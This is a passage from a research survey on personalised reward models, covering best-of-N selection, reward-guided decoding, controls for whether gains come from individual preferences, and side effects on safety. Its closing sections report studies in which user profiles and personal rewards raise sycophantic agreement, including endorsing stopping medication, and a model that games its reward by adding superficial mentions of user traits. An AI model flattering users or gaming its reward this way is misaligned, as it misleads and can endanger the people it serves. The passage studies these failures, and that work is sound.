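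Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, do not use a separate model for each user. Their seven-billion-parameter generator writes 64 candidate responses from a prompt that includes the user's profile. Four general-purpose reward models of about the same size were poor at choosing among these candidates. On nine datasets, the best of the four captured at most 23% of the gain available from perfect selection. On long-form questions, it did no better than taking a single response.

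Their alternative is a ranker with 2.8 million parameters that learns to predict a candidate's ROUGE-L score from the generator's internal representations of the request, the profile and the candidate. It beat all four reward models on every dataset, by 0.010 to 0.048 ROUGE-L, and took far less computation to run. Scoring the candidates with an eight-billion-parameter reward model took about as long as writing them, so Zhang and He's finding that scoring adds almost no overhead holds only for small scorers.

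On three datasets of personalised product recommendations, Ma and colleagues compared the ranker with methods that learn from each user's labelled comparisons. It scored about the same as VPL and higher than PAL, PReF and LoRe. They then replaced every user's personal data with another user's at the selection stage. For all the trained methods, including their own, the average ROUGE-L score changed by no more than 0.0008.

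So selection improved the text, but almost none of the improvement depended on who the user was. Ma and colleagues explain that the profile in the prompt had already made the candidates personal. The ranker then only had to pick the candidate closest to a real person's text, and it can learn much of how to do that from what such texts have in common. A gain from best-of-N is therefore weak evidence that a personal deviation is accurate.

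### Reward-guided decoding

Guided decoding avoids writing N responses. At each step, the system takes the language model's most probable next tokens and scores each token v as

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

Here π is the language model, y_{<t} is the text so far, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The system adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the process.

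Suppose the language model gives "First" a probability of 0.5 and "Briefly" 0.2, and the user's reward is 0.6 higher for "Briefly". The gap in log-probability is 0.92, so "Briefly" is chosen only if the reward's weight λ is above about 1.5. The language model's term favours likely text, which is usually fluent but can still be wrong or unhelpful, so the reward should keep its population baseline here too.

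Reward models usually learn from complete responses, but guided decoding uses them to score fragments. A reply that begins with "Unfortunately" might go on to refuse the request or to offer a good alternative, and the reward for the first word can't reflect which will follow.

Ma and colleagues use their small ranker to guide the generator, but only when the generator's next-token prediction is uncertain. The system calculates which change in the generator's internal numbers would raise the ranker's score, then boosts the tokens that fit that change. On short texts and long-form questions, this did about as well as choosing the best of two to four responses, while writing only one. On recommendations, it did at most as well as choosing the best of two. The method missed most of the gain from choosing among 64 candidates.

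### Whether reward accuracy predicts behaviour

Developers usually choose a personal reward model by its held-out accuracy. Rezk and colleagues tested whether that accuracy predicts results under guided decoding. They compared LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and other personal methods against shared rewards, using language models of up to seven billion parameters.

Besides reward accuracy, they measured policy accuracy, which is the share of comparisons where the full guided-decoding score puts the chosen response above the rejected one. It shows whether the reward still has the right effect after the language model's probabilities join it. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries whose users differ in one simple matter of style, the two measures often disagreed:

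| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without a reward | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both. Every other reward in the table made the ranking worse than using no reward. PAL had the highest reward accuracy, 87.0%, but didn't support guided decoding.

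Rezk and colleagues summarise the relationship with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On TL;DR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. This means the two measures agree on between 54% and about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are imprecise because only eight methods had both measures, and two unrelated rankings of eight methods often give a τ as far from zero as 0.3.

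Differences in scale could explain part of the mismatch. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so dividing every reward by ten leaves it unchanged. But in guided decoding, dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. In the example above, "Briefly" would then need a λ of more than 15. A developer should therefore tune λ separately for each reward model before comparing them.

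On PRISM, no personal method beat a shared reward. The shared reward's accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 52.8% to 74.3% for the personal ones. Those figures come from only one comparison for each of 139 new users, because policy accuracy took a lot of compute to calculate. On all the new users' comparisons, the shared reward still led but by less, scoring 64.5% against 62.7% for PReF, the best personal method. VPL and the shared reward had the highest policy accuracy, both around 64% to 66%, and τ was between 0.17 and 0.29.

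Neither kind of accuracy measures whether the system writes what the user wants. To test this, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The title a user actually gave a paper is both the chosen response in a comparison and a reference for judging newly written titles. New users had about 49 comparisons each.

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5 billion parameters | ROUGE-1, 7 billion parameters |
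|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 0.403 | 0.455 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 0.414 | 0.460 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 0.414 | 0.460 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 0.351 | 0.411 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 0.310 | 0.376 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 0.382 | 0.474 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 0.400 | 0.489 |

Across all the methods, reward accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with ROUGE-1. The shared reward and LoRe produced equally good titles, although their accuracy differed by 19 points. The second version of LoRe produced much worse titles than the shared reward despite matching its accuracy.

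The comparisons in Pref-LaMP are part of the problem. The rejected title comes from a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can often find the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the user. That would explain why a shared reward reaches 85%. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a researcher's taste in titles.

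Rezk and colleagues also show that evaluating a system with the reward that guided it is misleading. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the shared reward scored the title it had guided above the ordinary title 99.9% of the time, but ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.005. GenARM, a shared reward designed to score one token at a time, did the same 99.8% of the time, but its ROUGE-1 was slightly below the ordinary model's. Since GenARM is designed to score unfinished text, the difficulty of doing so can't be the whole problem.

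The simplest method scored highest with the larger language models. It retrieves up to eight of the user's past comparisons that resemble the current request and puts them in the prompt. With the seven-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.489, about 0.03 above the best guided method. It also scored highest with the three-billion-parameter model. The best guided methods did better with the two smaller models, perhaps because a small model makes poor use of a long prompt.

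Rezk and colleagues didn't test best-of-N because they considered it too slow, so their results don't show whether a personal reward helps in choosing among finished responses. Best-of-N can also be combined with prompting, as both studies of it put the user's past texts or profile in the prompt before selecting a response. A developer with a capable language model should start with retrieved examples, and add extra candidates and a personal reward only if they improve on that.

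## Testing whether a gain belongs to the person

A personal reward model can predict preferences better than an existing reward model without learning anything about individuals. The existing model reflects other people's judgements, so refitting a single shared reward to the current users' comparisons can improve predictions for everybody.

LoRe's published results show how large this effect can be. Bose and colleagues used the same embeddings to compare LoRe with a pretrained reward model and with a single shared reward refitted to the pooled comparisons.

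| Data | Pretrained reward | Shared refit | LoRe | Part of LoRe's gain that the shared refit also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different users | 77.3% | 86.4% | 93.8% | 55% |
| PersonalLLM, fairly similar users | 83.2% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 78% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 56.8% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 36% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 56.8% | 63.7% | 66.5% | 71% |

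With 50 more comparisons per training user on Reddit, the shared reward improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9, which halved LoRe's lead. So some of the original lead probably came from a poorly fitted shared reward. Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe led a shared reward by 6.2 points for new Reddit annotators, but Cai and colleagues found a lead of only 0.8 points with the same number of comparisons.

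### A formatting fault in LoRe's PRISM data

LoRe's largest published lead on real people was on PRISM, where it scored 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a shared refit and 58.0% for the pretrained reward. That result is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues traced it to the stray brackets described earlier, which LoRe's released code left around rejected responses but not chosen ones. Both the training and test pairs had these brackets, so a model could order almost every pair correctly by detecting them.

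When the two sides of each pair were formatted differently, LoRe ordered about 98% of held-out pairs correctly. Once Eldagla and colleagues fixed this fault by formatting both sides identically, it ordered about 59% correctly, the same as the pretrained reward. The fault had also made every column of the basis converge on the direction that detects brackets, and fixing it stopped this.

LoRe's authors indicated in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published accuracies. It is unclear how the fault led to 71% rather than 98%. A shared reward can detect brackets as easily as LoRe can, yet the published shared reward scored only 62.5%. The amount to subtract from the published figure is therefore unknown.

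The correction concerns PRISM, whose embeddings Eldagla and colleagues had to recompute. They did not rerun LoRe on PersonalLLM or the Reddit summaries, so the correction is not evidence for or against the results in the table above.

### Setting the deviation to zero

The most direct control is to set every user's deviation to zero in the fitted model and score the same unseen comparisons again. LoRe has no separate deviation, so the equivalent is to give every user the average weights.

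Eldagla and colleagues ran this control on 200 Community Alignment users, with about 9,000 held-out comparisons. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 columns, five times each. The pretrained reward model ordered 64.0% of pairs correctly. Reward Basis Decomposition did 3.0 percentage points better, and LoRe did 3.2 points worse. LoRe had overfitted badly, since it ordered 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs.

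The three-point gain came entirely from the shared direction. Removing all the personal terms changed accuracy by only −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across the fits. Without this test, researchers could have attributed the gain to personalisation.

That shared direction was specific to the dataset. A population direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained reward model's 63.6% on the same split. Much of what a refit learns may therefore reflect the dataset's particular labellers, prompts and responses, and all of it counts as a gain when the refit is compared with an untuned model.

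If the versions with and without personal terms ordered 5% of the 9,000 pairs differently, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.24 points. The test would then have detected a personal gain of one point but could have missed a gain of 0.3 points.

A heavy penalty on deviations could also produce a null result by shrinking the personal terms until they had no effect. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine penalties from 0 to 16. None gave a gain, and with no penalty the personal terms contributed −0.0012. This sweep skipped the values between 0 and 1, which could allow moderate deviations, but the tuning runs described earlier had covered 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with little effect on validation accuracy.

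### Another user's weights

If removing the deviations lowers accuracy, the next control gives each user another user's weights. A drop in accuracy shows that it matters whose weights the model uses. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own direction did no better than that of a randomly chosen other user, with a difference of about 0.00. This control adds little to the previous one if the fitted directions all lie close to the population direction, as they did on Community Alignment.

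The swap measures the difference between the user's own weights and a stranger's, not the gain over the population baseline. Suppose the baseline orders 66% of a user's comparisons correctly, the user's own weights order 68%, and a stranger's weights order 63%. Swapping the weights lowers accuracy by five points, but personalisation adds only two. The other three points come from the stranger's weights doing worse than the baseline. A study therefore needs to report the comparison with the baseline alongside the swap.

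### Planted preferences

A null result is informative only if the method could have found a personal preference. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on the 60 simulated users described earlier. On one split, another user's direction ordered 57.7% of a user's pairs correctly, 33 percentage points below the user's own direction. Over four random seeds, the user's own direction did better by an average of 40 points.

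In a second control, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They picked one direction and removed any preference the users' choices already showed along it. They split the users into two groups and shifted the embedding differences so that one group preferred higher values along that direction and the other preferred lower values. Each user had 15 comparisons, about as many as in the unmodified data.

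Test accuracy was 54% without a planted signal and 83% with a signal half as large as the median embedding difference. Scoring users with their own directions gave 88%, compared with 57% for a single direction. The results were almost the same for a random direction and for directions representing confidence and fluency.

This rules out a broken estimator, but the planted signal was very strong. If embedding differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length. The planted component was 1/2 of the total length, or 32 times as large. Making the signal eight times stronger left test accuracy at 83%, so even the weaker signal was well above the level at which detection becomes difficult. Finding that level would require planting weaker and weaker signals until the advantage disappeared.

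Both controls also generated preferences as directions in the embedding space, so a linear model could always represent them. The controls therefore can't show whether real people's preferences have that form.

### Similar users' histories

A system that reads a user's past texts has no deviation to set to zero, so researchers usually replace the user's whole history with a stranger's. The stranger's texts also tend to cover different topics, so the system may do worse because it lacks relevant examples. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the drop in performance comes from the change of topic.

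Their system assigned news articles to one of 15 categories. A small trained network compressed six of the user's past articles into eight vectors, which it passed to a frozen three-billion-parameter language model. There were 323 users and 1,605 test articles, and the team trained the system three times. They then kept each trained system fixed and changed only the history:

- A random user's history tests the usual swap.
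- A similar user's history comes from another real person whose articles have similar embeddings.
- A matched composite contains six articles from other users, chosen to match the original articles' categories and overall content. On average, they came from 5.8 different people.

| What the system received | Accuracy | Points below the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own history | 79.4% | – |
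| Matched composite | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Similar user's history | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| No history, hidden only at test time | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's history | 69.2% | 10.1 |

A composite history that belonged to no actual user came within 0.9 points of the real history, although the standard control would suggest that knowing the user is worth ten points. Even the 0.9-point gap is quite uncertain. Resampling the runs and users gave a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, while an interval based on the variation between the three training runs was −0.3 to 2.1.

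The article categories explain much of the ten-point loss. When the team reduced each history to six category labels with no article text, replacing a user's own labels with a random user's lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, or 86% of the full loss. Showing the user's own history instead of hiding it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on articles whose correct category appeared in the history and lowered it by 0.7 points on the others.

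The remaining 0.9 points don't necessarily measure identity, because the composite was less coherent than one person's history and its authors may have shared the user's tastes. Interest in a category can also be a real personal trait. If someone mostly writes about politics, a system can sensibly use that fact, but it has then learned something much broader than an individual's preferences.

### A model trained without history

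Hiding the history at test time gives a poor estimate of performance without personal data, because the system learned to rely on that history. Romanova and colleagues also trained a separate system without any history. It scored 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for the system whose history they hid, so the real gain from history was 2.3 points rather than 4.8.

With a random user's history, the model scored 7.9 points below this separate system, which was trained to work without any history. So about 78% of the 10.1-point penalty was harm from an irrelevant history, and only 22% was the lost benefit of the right one. Even with a similar user's history, the model scored 1.3 points below the separate system on this task.

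Likewise, a personal reward model should be compared with a shared reward that developers trained and tuned to work without user weights. Setting the deviations to zero gives a fair baseline for Reward Basis Decomposition because its training keeps almost all shared information in the population term. Other personal models may store shared information in the user weights, so deleting those weights could exaggerate the personal gain.

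### Users the model has never seen

A system can also recognise users from training and recall how they answered. All 323 users in the main news experiment appeared in the full training data. Romanova and colleagues therefore split the users into two halves, trained on each half separately, and tested the resulting systems on both halves.

| Advantage of the user's own history, in points | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
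|---|---|---|
| Over a random user's history | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Over a similar user's history | 3.2 (95% interval 0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Over a matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| Over hiding the history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

The random swap still produced a large penalty for unseen users. The advantage over a similar user's history shrank to 0.65 points, which is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and a useful gain. Training on half as many users may also have weakened the system.

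In another experiment, the team trained the system with each user permanently paired with a similar stranger's history. Its accuracy reached 78.9%, almost as high as when it was trained with the users' own histories. No two users shared a stranger, so the system could have used the stranger's history to recognize the user. It may instead have learned from the stranger's topics, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. When the team gave systems trained this way the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%.

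A smaller test on film tags gave a similar result for unseen users. Accuracy was about the same with their own histories (50.0%), similar users' histories (50.1%) and random users' histories (49.6%), but was lower with the history hidden (45.1%). The test used a single training run and did not include a separate system trained without histories.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared basis to 140 people in Community Alignment and adapted it to 60 unseen users. The pretrained reward scored 63.8% on those 60.

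| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction | After adapting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five comparisons, adaptation lowered average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, apparently because it fitted noise. A stronger penalty would have limited the loss, but could have improved accuracy only if the comparisons contained a usable personal signal.

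A gain that grows with more comparisons is evidence of personalisation only once the model beats the population baseline. The adapted model scored 1.6 points above the pretrained reward alone after five comparisons and 2.5 points above it after 25, which could be mistaken for learning users' preferences. The model started with a better shared reward, and adapting to five comparisons made that reward worse. Adapting to 25 did less damage, so the gain over the pretrained reward grew.

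### Scrambled profiles

Written profiles need their own wrong-user control, because adding any text to a prompt can change a model's output. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used profiles with seven facts about users of a Chinese AI assistant, including age group, region, education and how often they used AI. Seven assistants answered 1,000 requests with and without the user's profile, and a reward model trained on real users' choices then judged the pairs of answers.

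Without access to the profile, the reward model scored the unpersonalised answer higher 62.5% of the time. With the true profile, that figure fell to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points towards the personalised answers, though the unpersonalised answers still won more often. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile, and the other 3.3 or so appeared even with the wrong one. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift reflects a match between user and profile, which is true of somewhat more than half of it.

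On 800 pairs where a real user's behaviour showed which answer they preferred, the true profile raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. Reversing all seven facts in the profile changed accuracy by 7.3 points overall and by 17.4 points on the pairs that differed mainly in style. Adding an empty placebo changed it by only 0.1 points, so the reward model was responding to the content of the profile.

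It is less certain that the model interpreted that content correctly. A stricter test of whether judgements changed appropriately with the user's technical proficiency found no significant effect on 258 pairs. Many people also share the same seven facts, so the gain is evidence that types of user differ, but it doesn't show how much individuals differ within a type.

### Matched records from other people

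A user's past text can also help because it demonstrates the task. If a user once wrote a headline for an article about a bank merger, anybody's headline for a similar article might be just as useful. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Less Is Personal* with a system that selects records from a user's history for each request. For every selected record, they looked for other people's records on the same task with similar content, length and relevance to the request. The matching ignored what each person had done, such as the headline they wrote or the rating they gave.

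The main measure was how much the records raised the log-probability of the correct output, per token, compared with an empty history.

| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability | Task quality, with the user's own records set to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 99.1 |
| User's own, with actions shuffled between records | 0.018 | 98.7 |
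| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 98.0 |

Records from matched strangers gave 59% of the benefit of the user's own records. They also helped more than the user's own records did when shuffled so that each headline or rating was paired with the wrong item, apparently because the strangers' records were still coherent examples of the task.

The other 41% may be personal, although the selection process favours that result. Liu and colleagues trained their system to choose records that help more than matched replacements do, so the test examined records chosen partly for being distinctive. Matches were available for only 87.5% of the records, and people with very unusual records are probably harder to match. They describe the difference as the effect of replacing records for one fixed language model, not as a causal effect of user identity.

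### Why a personal gain might be missing

One explanation for the null results is that people have few stable individual preferences about the answers in these datasets. They may largely agree, or their choices may vary so much from day to day that there is little to learn. Community Alignment gives this explanation some support, because there was no personal gain even among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

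Too little data per person better explains the PRISM result. Fifteen comparisons were enough to sort users into two sharply opposed groups when the researchers created the difference themselves, but learning a thousand people's weaker and more varied preferences would take much more data. Even on Community Alignment, 37 people are too few to rule out a small gain or one limited to unusual users.

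The models may also be unable to represent how people's preferences differ. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one embedding network, two datasets and preferences that form linear directions. Their network came from a reward model trained to predict general preferences, so it may have discarded details that matter only to some people. They interpret the result as a limit on what their method recovered, not as evidence that individual preferences don't exist.

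*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of model matters. In each of its 5,648 shopping sessions, the task is to identify which of about 14 viewed products the user bought. Predictions were better with users' own histories than with shuffled or counterfactual ones, so the histories contained some information specific to the person.

Some models gained much more from that information than others. When the search query was vague, adding history raised a recommender trained on shopping data from 14.1% to 25.9% correct, and GPT-5.2 from 23.8% to 25.6%. Some of the recommender's larger gain may be due to its poor performance without the history it normally relies on, as in the news experiment. Shopping histories also reveal brands, sizes and budgets, which are more direct clues to the next purchase than past comparisons are to someone's taste in chatbot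 answers.

Held-out accuracy can also miss a real deviation. In the earlier example, the population favours an answer by 1.0 and a user's deviation is −0.5. The population baseline and a perfect personal model both pick that answer, so their accuracy is the same. But the baseline gives the answer a probability of 73%, when the correct figure for this user is 62%. Using the correct probability would reduce the average Bradley–Terry loss from 0.691 to 0.663. A null result for accuracy therefore rules out deviations that often reverse a choice, but not milder ones.

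Averages could hide a minority of users who benefit greatly, but this is hard to establish from a few test questions per user. In the news experiment, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping in a random history. Romanova and colleagues then reassigned the test results to users at random and found almost the same concentration. With about five questions per user, a few answers that turn out right or wrong by chance can make any user look unusual.

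The shortage of data is enough to explain the PRISM result. For Community Alignment, the individual signal may be small, or the embedding may miss part of it. Both explanations seem more plausible than a shortage of comparisons. Distinguishing between them would require asking people the same questions again, to measure how consistently they choose, and training a network together with the user weights on the same people.

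### A short protocol

Before running any controls, developers should check that the chosen and rejected texts have the same format, and tune a shared reward as carefully as the personal one. They should hold out whole users as well as whole prompts, report the loss alongside accuracy, and calculate uncertainty by resampling users. The last two tests below help interpret a null result.

| Test | What each outcome would show |
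|---|---|
| Compare the personal model with the tuned shared reward | If it does no better, these data don't justify a personal score. If it does better, the gain could still come from a better-fitted shared part. |
| Set every deviation to zero, or use the average weights | If accuracy stays the same, the gain came from the shared part. If it falls, the user weights contribute something. |
| Use a random user's weights or history, then a similar user's | If only the random swap hurts, the system has learned topics or broad types of user. If the similar user's data also hurt, it has learned something narrower. |
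| Train a separate model without user data | If it matches the personal model, the penalty from a swap is damage from wrong data and not a benefit from the right data. |
| Repeat the comparisons on users absent from training | If the gain disappears, the system may have memorised its training users. If it remains, newcomers can benefit. |
| Plant preferences of decreasing strength | If the method misses even strong ones, a null result means nothing. Otherwise, the weakest one it recovers shows how small a difference of that kind it could detect. |
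| Ask users some of the same questions again | If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, there is little stable difference to learn. If they are more consistent than that, more data or a more flexible model may help. |

For a shared-basis model, a developer with time for only one test should compare the adapted weights with the population weights on unseen users. This test requires no new data and no retraining of the basis, and it measures the improvement a new user would get.

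## Weighing the gains against losses in safety, general quality and fairness

A personal reward model can pass all of these tests and still make an assistant worse. Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether the model has become worse at recognising false or dangerous answers, or whether some people lost out even though the average rose. *When Personalization Meets Reality* examined these side effects alongside accuracy.

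### Eight methods on three datasets

The team compared six personal methods with two that ignore the user. The simplest personal method trains a separate reward model for each person. Personalized RM, from Li, Zhou and colleagues, pools everyone's data and learns a list of numbers for each user. It trains with both that user's numbers and a generic user's, which gives it a population baseline. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network to predict a user's new choices from their labelled examples. The other three were VPL, a user ID in the prompt, and a language model given three of the user's past comparisons.

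Only the Reddit summaries had real people as users, the five annotators who had labelled the most. PersonalLLM used eight existing reward models as its users. P-SOUPS used six simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, who disagreed about almost every pair of responses.

| Accuracy with the most training data | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
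|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Shared reward fitted to pooled choices | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| User ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

Separate models were a strong baseline on the simulated users. Personalized RM beat them by six points on P-SOUPS and the Reddit summaries, and by two on PersonalLLM. On the Reddit data, however, the existing, impersonal reward model also beat the separate models, and Personalized RM led it by only three points. The paper's most striking figure, a 36-point difference between methods, matches the gap between Personalized RM and the user-ID method on P-SOUPS, whose designers built in the disagreement among users.

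On P-SOUPS, pooling did worse than training separate models when data were scarce, which is when it ought to help most. With 1,000 training samples, Personalized RM scored 55%, compared with 74% for separate models. It scored higher than they did only with 10,000. Perhaps users who disagree about everything have too little in common for the shared part of the model to learn quickly.

### New users and a user in the minority

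The team tested new users only on PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. The shared reward scored 74% without adapting. Fine-tuning it on the new user's comparisons lowered accuracy to between 71% and 73%, and using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, as good as a separate model trained on the full dataset. But GPO was no better than chance on P-SOUPS and did worse than the shared reward on the Reddit summaries, so the result may not carry over to real new users.

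One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared reward correctly predicted this user's choices 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A separate model for this user scored 71% and Personalized RM scored 57%, even though Personalized RM was about three points better than separate models on average across all eight users. GPO did best for this user, at 81%, but scored below 50% for two others.

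VPL had the same accuracy as the shared reward for each of the eight users, which is the pattern posterior collapse would produce. Average accuracy alone would not show these per-user results, so developers should also report results for the users who disagree most with the majority.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

To look for side effects, the team fine-tuned an existing reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

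| Accuracy on RewardBench | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM, shared reward | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Reddit summaries, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Reddit summaries, shared reward | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, shared reward | 70% | 58% | 65% |

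The paper reports declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. The largest losses were all on the P-SOUPS dataset, where separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Their only 20-point loss was on chat. The user-ID method lost 22 points on safety and 30 on reasoning.

Fine-tuning on data that has little to do with safety or reasoning is a likelier cause of the losses than personalisation. The shared reward has no personal part and still lost 22 and 26 points, so personalisation can't be the main cause. The team froze the original parameters and trained only small adapters, but adapters still change the network's scores. Pooling the P-SOUPS users makes the problem worse, because their opposed choices amount to nearly random labels.

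The team published no safety figures for Personalized RM, the most accurate method, so it's unknown whether its extra accuracy came with a loss of safety. Methods that add no adapters and fit only a few user weights can't make the baseline less safe, but they can still choose a bad answer if the personal part of the score outweighs the baseline.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which of two generally good answers suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different user and each with a list of about five things that user needed the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those things and one that avoided them.

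Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the model rewrite any that fell short. On the user's personal needs, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 lower on helpfulness, so Ma and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the pairs differ only in personal fit.

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge tested, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject. The main test withheld all information about the user, so these scores measure how often general judgement is enough to find the right answer, not how well the model personalises. When given the true list of needs, it scored 98% to 99%. That isn't a realistic target for a personal model, because a user's history may not reveal what they need from a new question.

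Accuracy fell when the model was also given a profile made of the user's ten most relevant past questions and the background they had provided. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, since ordinary reward models are trained to score an answer to a question, not to interpret someone's history. The past questions also concern other problems, so the model has to infer what they imply for the present one.

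They therefore trained a planner, a language model that reads the question and the profile and lists the user's likely needs. The reward model then judges the answers against that list. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile. However, the planner was trained on thousands of other users' lists, so it may have learned what people generally want from such a question. Testing it with a stranger's profile would show how much of the gain came from the user's own profile.

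Adding a profile to reward models fine-tuned on a separate dataset helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an eight-billion-parameter model, but in only five of 15 with a three-billion-parameter one. The smaller model with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and no added profile had the highest score in every subject, between 69% and 71%.

The benchmark also only weakly predicts how well a reward model works in use. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For earlier personal benchmarks, it was 0.14 or less. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best answers with both methods. After reinforcement learning with no penalty for drifting from the original model, two of the six reward models left the language model worse at meeting users' needs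 than before training.

### How a personal deviation can do harm

Suppose a user feels better and asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. One answer advises asking a doctor first, and the other agrees that stopping is fine. The population baseline scores the first answer 2.0 and the second −1.0. This user has usually preferred agreeable answers, so the personal deviation adds −1.0 to the first score and +2.5 to the second. The totals are 1.0 and 1.5, so the system shows the second answer, even though it is dangerous.

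A personal reward model may correctly predict that a user would pick the agreeable answer. But the user might have shown that preference in conversations about films, where agreement does no harm. Most shared-basis models give a user one set of weights for every subject, so the model can also favor agreeable answers about medicine.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsing a belief. Pooled data show a weaker preference for agreement than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were in three datasets. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the chosen answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9%, a difference of 10.6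 points. The difference was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 on Community Alignment, and was often largest where the user was right. Because these figures are averages, a minority with a strong preference for flattery would barely change them, but a model that scores each user's deviation from the population is designed to detect such people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 language models prompts that invited unwarranted agreement, each written for a particular synthetic persona. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that persona before the prompt raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Using a different persona's profile changed the rate little, so the effect depended on the profile matching the prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025)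 also links memory profiles to more agreement, except in Llama 4 Scout.

Those experiments put the profile in a prompt. A third experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is closer to a personal reward model because it used values as rewards. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on rewards that favoured values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and on rewards that favoured the opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second. They had picked 20 values likely to show an effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, rewarding a direction that seems to mean "supportive" could also make a model somewhat more flattering.

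Personal rewards can also favour answers that only look personal. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a personalised Bradley–Terry reward in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*. The model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the reward considerably but hardly improved the answer.

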